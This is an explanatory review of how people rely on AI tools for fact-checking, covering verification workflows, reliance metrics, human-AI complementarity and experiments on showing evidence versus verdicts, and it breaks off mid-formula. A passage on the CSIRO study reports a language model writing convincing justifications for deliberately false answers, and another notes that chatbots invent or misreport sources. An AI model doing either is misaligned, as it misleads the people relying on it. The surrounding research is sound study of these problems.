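# Designing AI tools for checking misinformation so that people rely on them appropriately

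## How AI helps to check claims, and where reliance goes wrong

Fact-checking means investigating whether a public claim is accurate and publishing the finding with the evidence for it. It grew out of journalism and became a distinct occupation over roughly the past twenty years. Independent organisations such as Snopes in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check what politicians, news outlets and social media users claim in public. Many newsrooms also check their own reporters' copy before publication. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) reports that a single verdict can take hours or even days.

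Developers have built AI systems for nearly every part of fact-checking, and ordinary readers now ask chatbots to check claims too. These systems are accurate enough to be worth consulting, but they still make enough mistakes that someone has to catch them. Whether they help therefore depends on both their accuracy and whether people follow them when they are right and overrule them when they are wrong. Researchers call this behavior appropriate reliance and have several formal ways of measuring it.

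### One claim through four steps

Fact-checkers in different countries follow much the same routine. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) divide it into choosing a claim, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict and writing up the result. They interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in mid-2024 and found AI in use at every step, mostly as small tools that each do one thing.

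Suppose a post spreads through the fictional city of Port Ellery after a night of heavy rain. It shows a photograph of an underground station flooded with knee-deep brown water, captioned "Port Ellery Central this morning. The council cut drainage spending by 40% last year."

Someone first has to pick this post out of thousands. Monitoring software scans social media, separates statements that evidence could settle from opinion, and ranks them. It drops "The council is a disgrace" and keeps the sentence with the percentage. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) reports that Full Fact and the Spanish fact-checker Maldita have systems that use large language models to find and classify claims across millions of sentences, and that a newer version puts the most damaging narratives first. Mistakes at this stage do fairly little harm. Most of the people Warren and colleagues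 interviewed gave little thought to how such tools work, because they had other ways of noticing a claim that one tool missed.

The fact-checker now needs the council's accounts and the origin of the photograph. Professionals insist on primary sources like these and avoid citing news reports about them. AI can estimate where a picture was taken or find the drainage line in a 300-page budget. In Port Ellery's budget, drainage spending falls from £5.0 million to £4.8 million, a cut of 4%; someone later dropped the decimal point when repeating the figure. An image search finds the photograph of the flooded station in a three-year-old news report from another city. Automated systems are weaker at this than the example suggests, because they tend to draw on news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks, which are easier to process than raw records. Six of the ten interviewees also described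 bad experiences using chatbots as a source of evidence, though they were using the chatbots of 2024.

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that checks claims in stages. It plans web searches, retrieves and summarises pages, combines the summaries, searches again if it needs more evidence, and then judges the claim. Running on a small language model, it reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a standard test set of real-world claims. New claims are harder to check because little evidence exists yet. Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and compared the fact-checkers' verdicts with those of RealTiCheck, a system the researchers had built. RealTiCheck has an adjustable threshold for how much of the evidence must back a claim before the system counts it as supported. With the threshold at 75%, the fact-checkers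 also judged 88% of the claims that the system had marked as supported to be supported. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between wrongly supporting claims and missing sound ones.

A system of this kind would probably mark the Port Ellery claim as refuted, but a human editor might hesitate because spending did fall. Some organisations, including Full Fact, avoid this problem by publishing a verdict of one or more sentences instead of a label. "The cut was 4%, and the photograph shows another city" is more useful to a reader than "false". Warren and colleagues' interviewees were also more sceptical of using AI for the verdict than for any other step.

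Last, someone writes the article, with enough sources and steps for a reader to repeat the check. Fact-checkers use chatbots at this stage to polish their English, write summaries and draft video scripts. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a research competition in which systems draft the whole article and earn marks for accurate and complete citations. Each system receives the original verdict along with the claim and the documents, so it writes up a judgement that people have already made.

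### Whether a claim is true and whether a file is authentic

The photograph in the Port Ellery post is genuine and unaltered, but the post is false because its caption gives the wrong city and year for the flood. A detector, meaning a tool that estimates whether someone used AI to make or alter an image, recording or video, would be right to find no sign of AI. ClaimCheck and RealTiCheck assess whether a claim is true, while detectors such as Hive Moderation, which several fact-checkers use, assess whether a file is authentic and typically return a percentage. A user can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a correct detector result by reading "no sign of AI" as "true".

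A picture made or edited with AI can also accompany a true claim. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) discusses a post about John F. Kennedy's back brace, illustrated with an indoor scene of someone fastening the brace on him. A check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that some companies' image generators add to their output, showed that the picture had been made or edited with AI, but not which part of it. Yet Kennedy did wear a brace, and an auction house has published a different photograph of him in one. The post also blamed the brace for his death, a separate claim that a review of his medical records treats as disputed.

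People who show a picture to a chatbot usually ask "is this real?", which combines two questions: whether the file is genuine and whether its caption is accurate. Full Fact (2026) has recorded failures on both. From February 2026, just before publishing each of their own checks, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about the claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They counted 39 major errors in five months. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of an aircraft window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro classed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published its article. Grok and another Gemini model mistook a video of Spanish football fans for a protest in Albania, which is an error about the caption rather than the file.

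### Trust and reliance

Reliance is whether a person adopts AI output, adjusts towards it or sets it aside. An Indian fact-checker told Warren and colleagues about being roughly 50% sure that an item was AI-generated, then becoming more confident after a detector also labelled it that way. Researchers can observe reliance in people's answers and in the order of their clicks. For instance, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) followed 22 people as they checked 131 claims in data-driven articles. Nine mostly took a first verdict from the AI and then confirmed it by hand with charts or tables, while one never used AI to verify anything.

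Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and it does not always match reliance. A Polish fact-checker in Warren and colleagues' study found it "bizarre" that her profession uses black-box detectors to show readers what they should not believe, but she used them anyway. A developer who asked her only whether she trusted the detectors would have wrongly predicted that she did not use them.

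Over-reliance means following the AI where it is wrong. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election, describes a clear example. A journalist at the newspaper Dagbladet relied heavily on AI tools to work out the parties' positions for an election quiz. The quiz contained errors, which she acknowledged came from her use of AI. She said she was "not very good at economic policy", so she was poorly placed to notice what the tool had overlooked. Some researchers use the term over-reliance only when people do worse on such cases than they would have done without the AI. It is hard to say whether she did, since she might have made errors of her own in a field she knew badly.

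A newsroom as a whole can also slide into over-reliance. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 works on AI and journalism, argues that editorial judgement passes to language models without anyone adopting a policy to that effect. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it.

Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person gives a wrong answer even though the AI supplied the right one. For example, an AI search tool might find a three-year-old match for the photograph, but Port Ellery's fact-checker, misled by a chatbot the month before, might dismiss it and report that the photograph shows last night's flood. Such cases are documented less often than the Dagbladet errors because hardly anyone records good advice that went unused.

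An invented example shows how people lose correct answers by relying on a tool too much or too little. Suppose a tool is right on 80 claims out of 100, and a fact-checker working alone is right on 70, including 12 of the 20 that the tool gets wrong. A fact-checker who always accepts the tool's answer gets 80 right but loses those 12. One who always ignores the tool stays at 70, missing 22 claims that only the tool got right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 92 right. Nobody achieves that in practice, but it means that good design could add up to 12 correct answers to the 80 that come from always accepting the tool's answer.

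Full Fact's 39 errors are a fair reason not to trust chatbots completely, but Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the figure is not an error rate. Google also objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the images themselves. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) gives a reason not to dismiss chatbots completely either. In it, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than the search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. People who avoid chatbots and use search engines instead may therefore be giving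 up the better source, at least for propaganda of this kind. Full Fact's experience suggests much more caution when checking images from very recent news.

### Who uses the tools

Professional fact-checkers have to defend their verdicts in public, so they want sources they can open and steps that readers can repeat. Some Polish, Nigerian and Indian interviewees preferred free tools because their readers could then run the same check. Money also matters because many fact-checking organisations are small. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, and 61.7% of them had ten or fewer full-time employees. Language can be an obstacle too. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that most AI tools could not understand his accent.

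Reporters on deadline have less time, often know less about the subject, and tend to use whatever tools are at hand. Chris Moran of the Guardian told the Reuters Institute's conference that the AI tools that turned out to matter were the generic ones any journalist can open in a browser, and he warned against using them for unfamiliar tasks. The Dagbladet quiz illustrates why. A reporter in that position needs the tool to show where it is likely to be wrong, since she may not spot the errors herself.

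Members of the public usually want a quick answer and have no editor to support them. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, often stand in for the public in experiments, but they judge claims a researcher has picked and lose little by being wrong. Results from these groups do not automatically apply to professionals. Warren and colleagues point out that researchers have tested explanations of AI verdicts almost entirely on laypeople from a few Western countries, and they cite one experiment in which written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists.

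### A tool without a true-or-false label

The Verification Assistant is a good example of the tools now available to professionals. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one component of the Verification Plugin, a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users. The University of Sheffield and the news agency AFP's Medialab developed it with a panel of journalists and fact-checkers.

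A user pastes in the address of an article or post, or uploads an image or video. The software extracts the text, pictures and links and sends them to several analysis services at once. It then displays the results side by side, with no overall verdict:

- earlier fact-checks that match the text or the images, each with a link to the original
- a note on the source and on every linked site, which reads "Warning" if a list names the site as unreliable, "Mention" if it has come up in a debunk, and "Fact Checker" if it is one
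- the images and videos on the page, with suggested forensic tools for each
- "credibility signals" in the text, including its topic, genre, persuasion techniques, subjectivity and the likelihood that a machine wrote it

For most signals, the display highlights the sentences that produced the result, and a slider lets the user set how strong a signal must be to appear.

This design leaves the judgement to the user, which removes one route to over-reliance, but others remain. The signals describe how a text is written, which is not direct evidence of whether it is true. For example, the classifiers would very likely label "The council cut drainage spending by 40% last year" as objective and human-written, whether or not it was true. The classifiers also differ greatly in quality. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses, the subjectivity classifier scores between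 0.74 and 0.87 depending on the language, while the persuasion-technique classifier scores 0.42 on the more favourable of two ways of averaging. Both highlight sentences in the same way, so the highlighting does not show this difference. After users asked for help in reading the results, the developers added pop-ups that explain what each classifier measures.

Seventy-two people at a fact-checkers' conference gave the Assistant a moderate 3.56 out of 5 for overall satisfaction. It received 18,106 requests in 2025, or about one for every eight users of the plugin. Nearly 31% of requests failed because the software could not extract the page.

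### How widely fact-checkers used AI in 2026

The best figures come from the International Fact-Checking Network, which surveyed its members in February 2026 about the previous year. Of the organisations that answered, 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work and another 27.7% had tested some without adopting them. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. Research was the most common use, at 77.4%, followed by translation at 55.5%. Half had formal guidelines. Looking three years ahead, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role and 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% the year before.

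That last expectation may become outdated. In November 2026 Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, let an AI agent work through 82 newly collected photographs overnight and judged the results better than almost any person could have produced. Caulfield predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising batches of AI-led checks, which is one version of the case for letting AI go first. The evidence is Caulfield's own assessment of a single run, with no count of errors, and Caulfield adds that the output still "requires human validation".

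## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

Caulfield's overnight run tested what an AI can produce but did not test how people use it. To measure reliance, a researcher also has to know what each person would have answered without the AI. If a fact-checker calls the Port Ellery claim false after a tool does, she may have followed the tool or already thought the claim was false.

### Judging twice, or comparing two groups

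Most researchers measure appropriate reliance by having participants judge a claim alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer. This design comes from older research on how people take advice from other people. The participant's first answer, the AI's answer and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this two-stage design. Researchers classified the eight outcomes differently. Ten of the studies counted every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong. Another ten used a narrower definition from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which covers only cases where the person and the AI began with different answers. The other two looked at whether the AI's influence on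 people was beneficial or harmful.

The definitions differ when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Those used in ten studies would count this as over-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI only confirmed what the person already thought. They see an ethical difference between an AI leading someone to abandon a right answer and an AI agreeing with someone who would have been wrong anyway.

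A drawback of asking for a first answer is that it changes the task. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, and has thought about the claim for longer than a hurried reader who sees the AI's verdict straight away. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this is partly why people in their experiment followed so little good advice.

The alternative is to give the AI to one group and not to another, then compare the two groups' accuracy on the claims that the AI gets wrong. Suppose 60% of people working alone judge such claims correctly, but only 45% of people with the AI do. The AI has then lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. This is a net figure, since a poor answer from the AI may also have prompted a few people to look harder. The design is closer to ordinary use, but it cannot show which individuals changed their minds. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues,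 2025) used it at Google DeepMind to study how people check sentences written by an AI. In the baseline, 475 people rated 1,918 sentences without help. Separate sets of raters then worked with different versions of an AI assistant.

### Two ratios and 100 claims

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for the two-stage design:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with the person wrong and the AI right in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
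- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with the person right and the AI wrong in which the person holds firm.

Both run from 0 to 100%, and a person who reached 100% on both would always pick the right answer when the two disagreed.

Suppose, as before, that a fact-checker working alone is right on 70 of 100 claims and an AI is right on 80. This time both are right on 60 claims and both are wrong on 10. Only the fact-checker is right on another 10, and only the AI is right on the remaining 20. The table compares three ways of using the AI, assuming the fact-checker keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

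| | Claims | Always follows the AI | Switches on 14 of 20, holds on 6 of 10 | Always picks the right answer of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct answers** | | **80** | **80** | **90** |
| Relative AI reliance | | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | | 0% | 60% | 100% |

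Always following the AI gives 80 correct answers, and so does switching on 14 and holding on 6. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish a fact-checker who always follows the AI from one who overrules it on more than a third of their disagreements. Accuracy was still the most common measure in the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, with 16 using it.

The example also shows how much the choice of definition matters. The fact-checker in the middle column gives a wrong answer on 14 of the 20 claims that the AI gets wrong, so her over-reliance is 70% on the broad definition. But she would have got ten of those 14 wrong without the AI. The narrower definition counts only the ten claims she would have got right on her own. The AI misled her on four of them, so her over-reliance is 40%.

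Some design changes raise one of the two ratios and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Each effect could have been anywhere from slight to large. A single combined score can hide such a trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). Explanations had apparently made people slightly more willing to follow the AI in general, which improves the overall score as long as the AI is usually right.

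Both ratios score decisions by their outcomes, but following an AI that is nearly always right is sensible even when it happens to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. It then separates the shortfall that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the shortfall that comes from following it in the wrong cases.

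This separates the two fact-checkers who both scored 80 on the 100 claims. Assume that the information on screen is good enough for an ideal decision-maker to score 90. The person and the AI disagree on 30 claims, and the ideal is to follow the AI on 20 of them. The fact-checker who always defers follows it on all 30, and her whole loss of ten answers comes from following it too often. The more selective fact-checker follows it on 18, close to the ideal 20. An ideal decision-maker limited to following the AI 18 times would still get 88 right, so she loses two answers by following it too seldom and eight by following it on the wrong claims. She needs help seeing which of the AI's answers are wrong, since encouraging her to trust it more would recover very little.

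Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reanalysed an earlier experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.

### Complementarity

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they are more accurate together than either is alone. In the example they would need at least 81 correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues express the condition for beating the AI in terms of the two ratios:

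relative self-reliance × claims only the person gets right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × claims only the AI gets right

The left side counts the correct answers the person keeps when the AI is wrong, and the right side counts the correct answers the person misses by rejecting good advice. For the selective fact-checker, both sides equal 6, so she only matches the AI. If she kept her correct answer on eight claims where the AI was wrong, instead of six, the team would score 82. When the person is more accurate than the AI, the team has to beat the person instead, so the person must gain more correct answers by switching to the AI's answer than they lose by following bad advice.

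The best-known evidence on whether people and AI together do better than either alone comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The results varied a great deal, and these averages don't show how many teams did better than both the person and the AI alone.

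Much of the variation depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams outperformed both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who know a subject well can also tell when the AI is wrong. The results are therefore much more encouraging for specialist fact-checkers than for reporters working outside their field.

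Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for the papers and extract the numbers, and found nearly the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

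Experiments may make human–AI teams look worse than they would be in practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In 64 of them, participants never found out which of their answers were right, so they could not learn where the AI tended to fail. Teams that got feedback seemed to do somewhat better, but the evidence is tentative, and no study had compared the same task with and without feedback.

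Complementarity is possible in fact-checking too. Jain and colleagues let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people, along with the evidence the AI had found. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

### When the person and the AI have the same evidence

One reason teams fall short may be that both partners have looked at the same material. Suppose a reader has seen a news report that repeats the 40% figure for Port Ellery. She asks a chatbot, which finds the same report and tells her the claim is true. She now feels surer, but she still has only one source. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating overlapping pieces of evidence as independent.

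In November 2026, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, published a mathematical model of the problem. It has four main ingredients:

- how informative the person's evidence is, and how informative the AI's is
- the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has
- the person's awareness of that overlap
- the person's trust, which here means the weight they put on the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight

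This is a different use of "trust" from the attitude that questionnaires measure, because Kong and colleagues infer it from people's answers. The model expresses evidence as a log-likelihood ratio, a number that is positive if the evidence favours "true" and negative if it favours "false". Independent pieces of evidence can simply be added together. A person who ignores the overlap therefore computes

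own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

and answers "true" if the total is above zero. Any evidence that both of them hold enters the sum twice.

The main result is a map of when such a person does best working with the AI, when she does better alone, and when the AI does better alone. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and gives the AI full weight. If half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, the formulas imply that the two together are more accurate than either alone as long as the AI is less than about 75% accurate. Above that, the AI alone is more accurate. If 90% of its evidence overlaps with hers, working together is best only when the AI is between about 68% and 71% accurate. Below that range she does better alone, and above it the AI does.

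When the person and the AI draw on much of the same evidence, making a weak AI somewhat better can reduce the team's accuracy, because the person has more shared evidence to count twice. Giving the AI less than full weight can help by limiting this double counting, but it wastes good advice once the AI is strong. Someone who correctly allowed for the overlap and gave the AI its proper weight would never do worse than the better of the two working alone.

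Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, whose accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

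The workers could have gained more. They gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1% accuracy, while GPT-4o alone reached 88.4%. With Llama they did about as well as Llama alone. Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's, using the worker's confidence and the AI's record on each question. When the two disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule did not use, and with a weaker AI, access to the reasoning apparently mattered more than the right level of trust.

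The experiment supports the finding of undertrust much better than the warning about double counting. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far too low for double counting to make anyone worse off, and the data ruled out the extreme case in which people ignore overlap completely. The tasks also did not involve fact-checking, and both models are now old. Overlap could well be higher when a reader and a chatbot search the same web pages. If so, a reader who has seen only news coverage would get more help from a tool that retrieves the council's accounts than from one that finds another article with the same figure.

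### What the measures miss

All these measures compare final answers with the truth, but a fact-checker also has to publish the evidence. Suppose a tool correctly calls the Port Ellery claim false, but only because it has read another city's budget. A fact-checker who agrees is scored as accurate, even though her article cites the wrong document. If she already thought the claim was false, the two ratios leave the case out. People are also likely to be careless in such cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

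Researchers can measure reliance on each step of a fact-check as well as on the verdict. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) measured both in 233 people who checked claims that combined several facts. One claim said that a certain agreement was a treaty, that it extended trade rules to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it. Participants who relied appropriately on the AI for the separate facts also tended to rely appropriately on its overall verdict.

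The opposite problem is a wrong verdict that comes with useful evidence. A tool might misread the council's budget and call the claim true, but link to the right page. A reader who also believed the claim could open the link, see the 4% cut and change her mind. The tool helped her, but Schemmer and colleagues' ratios exclude the case because she and the AI both started out wrong. Such help can matter in practice. On the 280 sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided raters. The search results and quotations it had collected still made the raters more accurate.

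Test sets can also mislead, because researchers often include far more AI errors than a user would meet. They do this because a highly accurate AI would give participants few chances to overrule it. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 crowdworkers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, but they picked the 16 reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. When participants saw only the AI's answer, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. They got 54% of their final answers right, compared with the AI's 50%.

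A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the choice of reviews. Suppose people working alone are right 55% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. The two ratios then give 54% accuracy on the test set, as in the experiment. If the AI were right on 86% of the reviews, the same behaviour would give about 64% accuracy, 22 points lower than accepting every AI answer. In practice people might follow such an AI more often, but a test set on which the AI is wrong half the time cannot show whether they would. The choice of participants also matters. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies relied on laypeople or crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI.

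Trust questionnaires are cheaper than these experiments, but they are a poor substitute. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. People who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to accept its good advice but slightly less likely to resist its bad advice, so a high trust score doesn't show whether someone relies on the AI appropriately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed it, which means their answers accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in their behavior. People who used the underlying evidence also reported relying on the AI less, so a developer who used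 only the questionnaire could mistake careful checking for a lack of interest in the tool.

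## Showing the evidence

An assistant that checks a claim searches the web, reads what it finds and selects a few sentences before it gives a verdict. Its designer has to decide how much of this to show. Many researchers favour showing the evidence and leaving out the verdict, so that people have to judge for themselves. Experiments published since October 2025 support that advice for claims that the AI often gets wrong, but support it much less for an AI that is nearly always right.

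### From a sentence to a quotation

The assistant that Jain and colleagues built shows how evidence reaches the screen. It is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they trained on examples written by people who followed the same five steps. Given the Port Ellery post, it would work roughly like this:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims. "The council cut drainage spending by 40% last year" contains at least two, that spending fell and that it fell by 40%.
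2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim. A query returns about five results, each with a snippet of a sentence or two from the page.
3. It picks the most relevant quotations from the snippets and numbers them.
4. It writes a short account of whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations by number.
5. It rates each claim and then the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

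An ordinary program then checks the result. Each quotation must match a search snippet word for word, each explanation must cite at least one quotation, and every quotation must be cited. Chatbots sometimes invent sources or misreport them, and matching the text is a simple way to catch altered quotations without using another AI. The assistant makes 50 attempts at every sentence, and about 33 pass on average. Some of the failures are probably formatting errors, so the failure rate does not measure how often the assistant misquotes. The most common verdict among the attempts that pass becomes the assistant's verdict, and the user sees the evidence from one of the attempts that reached it.

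A word-for-word match shows only that the quotation appears in the snippet. The program doesn't check the rest of the page, where the next sentence might reverse the meaning. It would also accept an exact quotation from a campaign leaflet that repeats the 40% figure. Jain and colleagues told their users that the quoted text did come from the page but warned that it might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

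### Ten groups and 280 sentences

Jain and colleagues recruited paid raters through Prolific, a website for online studies, to find out which parts of this output help. They screened the raters for general competence but not for skill in fact-checking. The raters judged whether single sentences from answers Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024 were accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Because these were an AI's ordinary statements, the task differs from checking a viral post that someone wrote to mislead.

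One group worked without help, and nine groups each saw a different display, with about 72 people per group. Everyone could also search the web. The main results cover the 280 sentences mentioned earlier, on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower and its verdict was right 60.5% of the time.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
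| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | clearly worse |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

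A figure caption in the paper also gives 69.3% for the unaided group, but only the 67.3% in the appendix fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is calculated from the other numbers in its row.

Search results with quotations were the only display that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Raters given this display never saw the assistant's verdict. They did better than people working alone on sentences where the verdict was right, and no worse where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict made the assistant more persuasive whether or not it was right. Raters then scored about 15 points above the unaided group where the assistant was right and about 16 points below it where the assistant was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also caused over-reliance. Showing only the verdict had a smaller effect, which may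 have been due to chance.

Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, even though they included the snippets the assistant quoted from. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the results. But this group also spent the longest on each sentence, so it seems more likely that they read a lot and got little from it. If so, the assistant helped by choosing the passages. A designer can keep the full list of results behind a button, but it is a poor substitute for two or three quotations.

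The case for quotations is weaker than it looks in the table. The improvement had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing nine displays with the unaided group. Quotations also did significantly better than only two of the other eight displays. When Jain and colleagues offered new groups a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, the advantage shrank to 72.4% against 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and it disappeared in a later wave with practised raters. The harm from adding reasoning and a verdict is much better established, because it was far too large to be due to chance and persisted when raters had money at stake. The experiment therefore gives a stronger reason to hide the verdict on doubtful claims than to expect large gains from quotations.

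### A whole document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared evidence and explanation in a simpler task. They asked 162 American crowdworkers to mark 15 answers as correct or incorrect. An AI had extracted the answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced some with plausible false ones, so that 30% were wrong on average.

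A third of the participants could read the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula selected because they shared the most distinctive words with the AI's answer. The rest read an explanation written by a language model and could not see the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
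| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| True answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| False answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages and the fact that 70% of the answers were true. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The people who read explanations missed more than half of the false answers. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who read the whole article and 4.3 for those who read passages. Anyone looking only at overall accuracy and speed might still choose the explanation.

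This was a harsh test of explanations. Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify every answer, including the false ones, and it objected only some of the time. Participants believed that a second AI was checking the first. A model free to disagree would presumably mislead people less often.

People who saw passages rejected more of the true answers than people who had the whole article, about 16% compared with 9%. This happened mainly with answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats or a summary of the main finding. Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected an answer when three paragraphs were too few to confirm it. For simple answers such as a location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. Similarly, one budget line is enough to check a claim that drainage spending was cut by 40%, but checking a claim that Port Ellery's council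 "has neglected flood protection for years" would require the whole budget, and probably several earlier ones.

### When a verdict helps more

In both experiments the AI was wrong unusually often, on 30% of answers in one and almost 40% of sentences in the other. Suppose people kept behaving in the same way with a better AI, and let *p* be the share of its verdicts that are right. From Jain and colleagues' figures, expected accuracy would then be:

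- with quotations: 79.3*p* + 64.0(1 − *p*)
- with quotations, reasoning and verdict: 86*p* + 45(1 − *p*)

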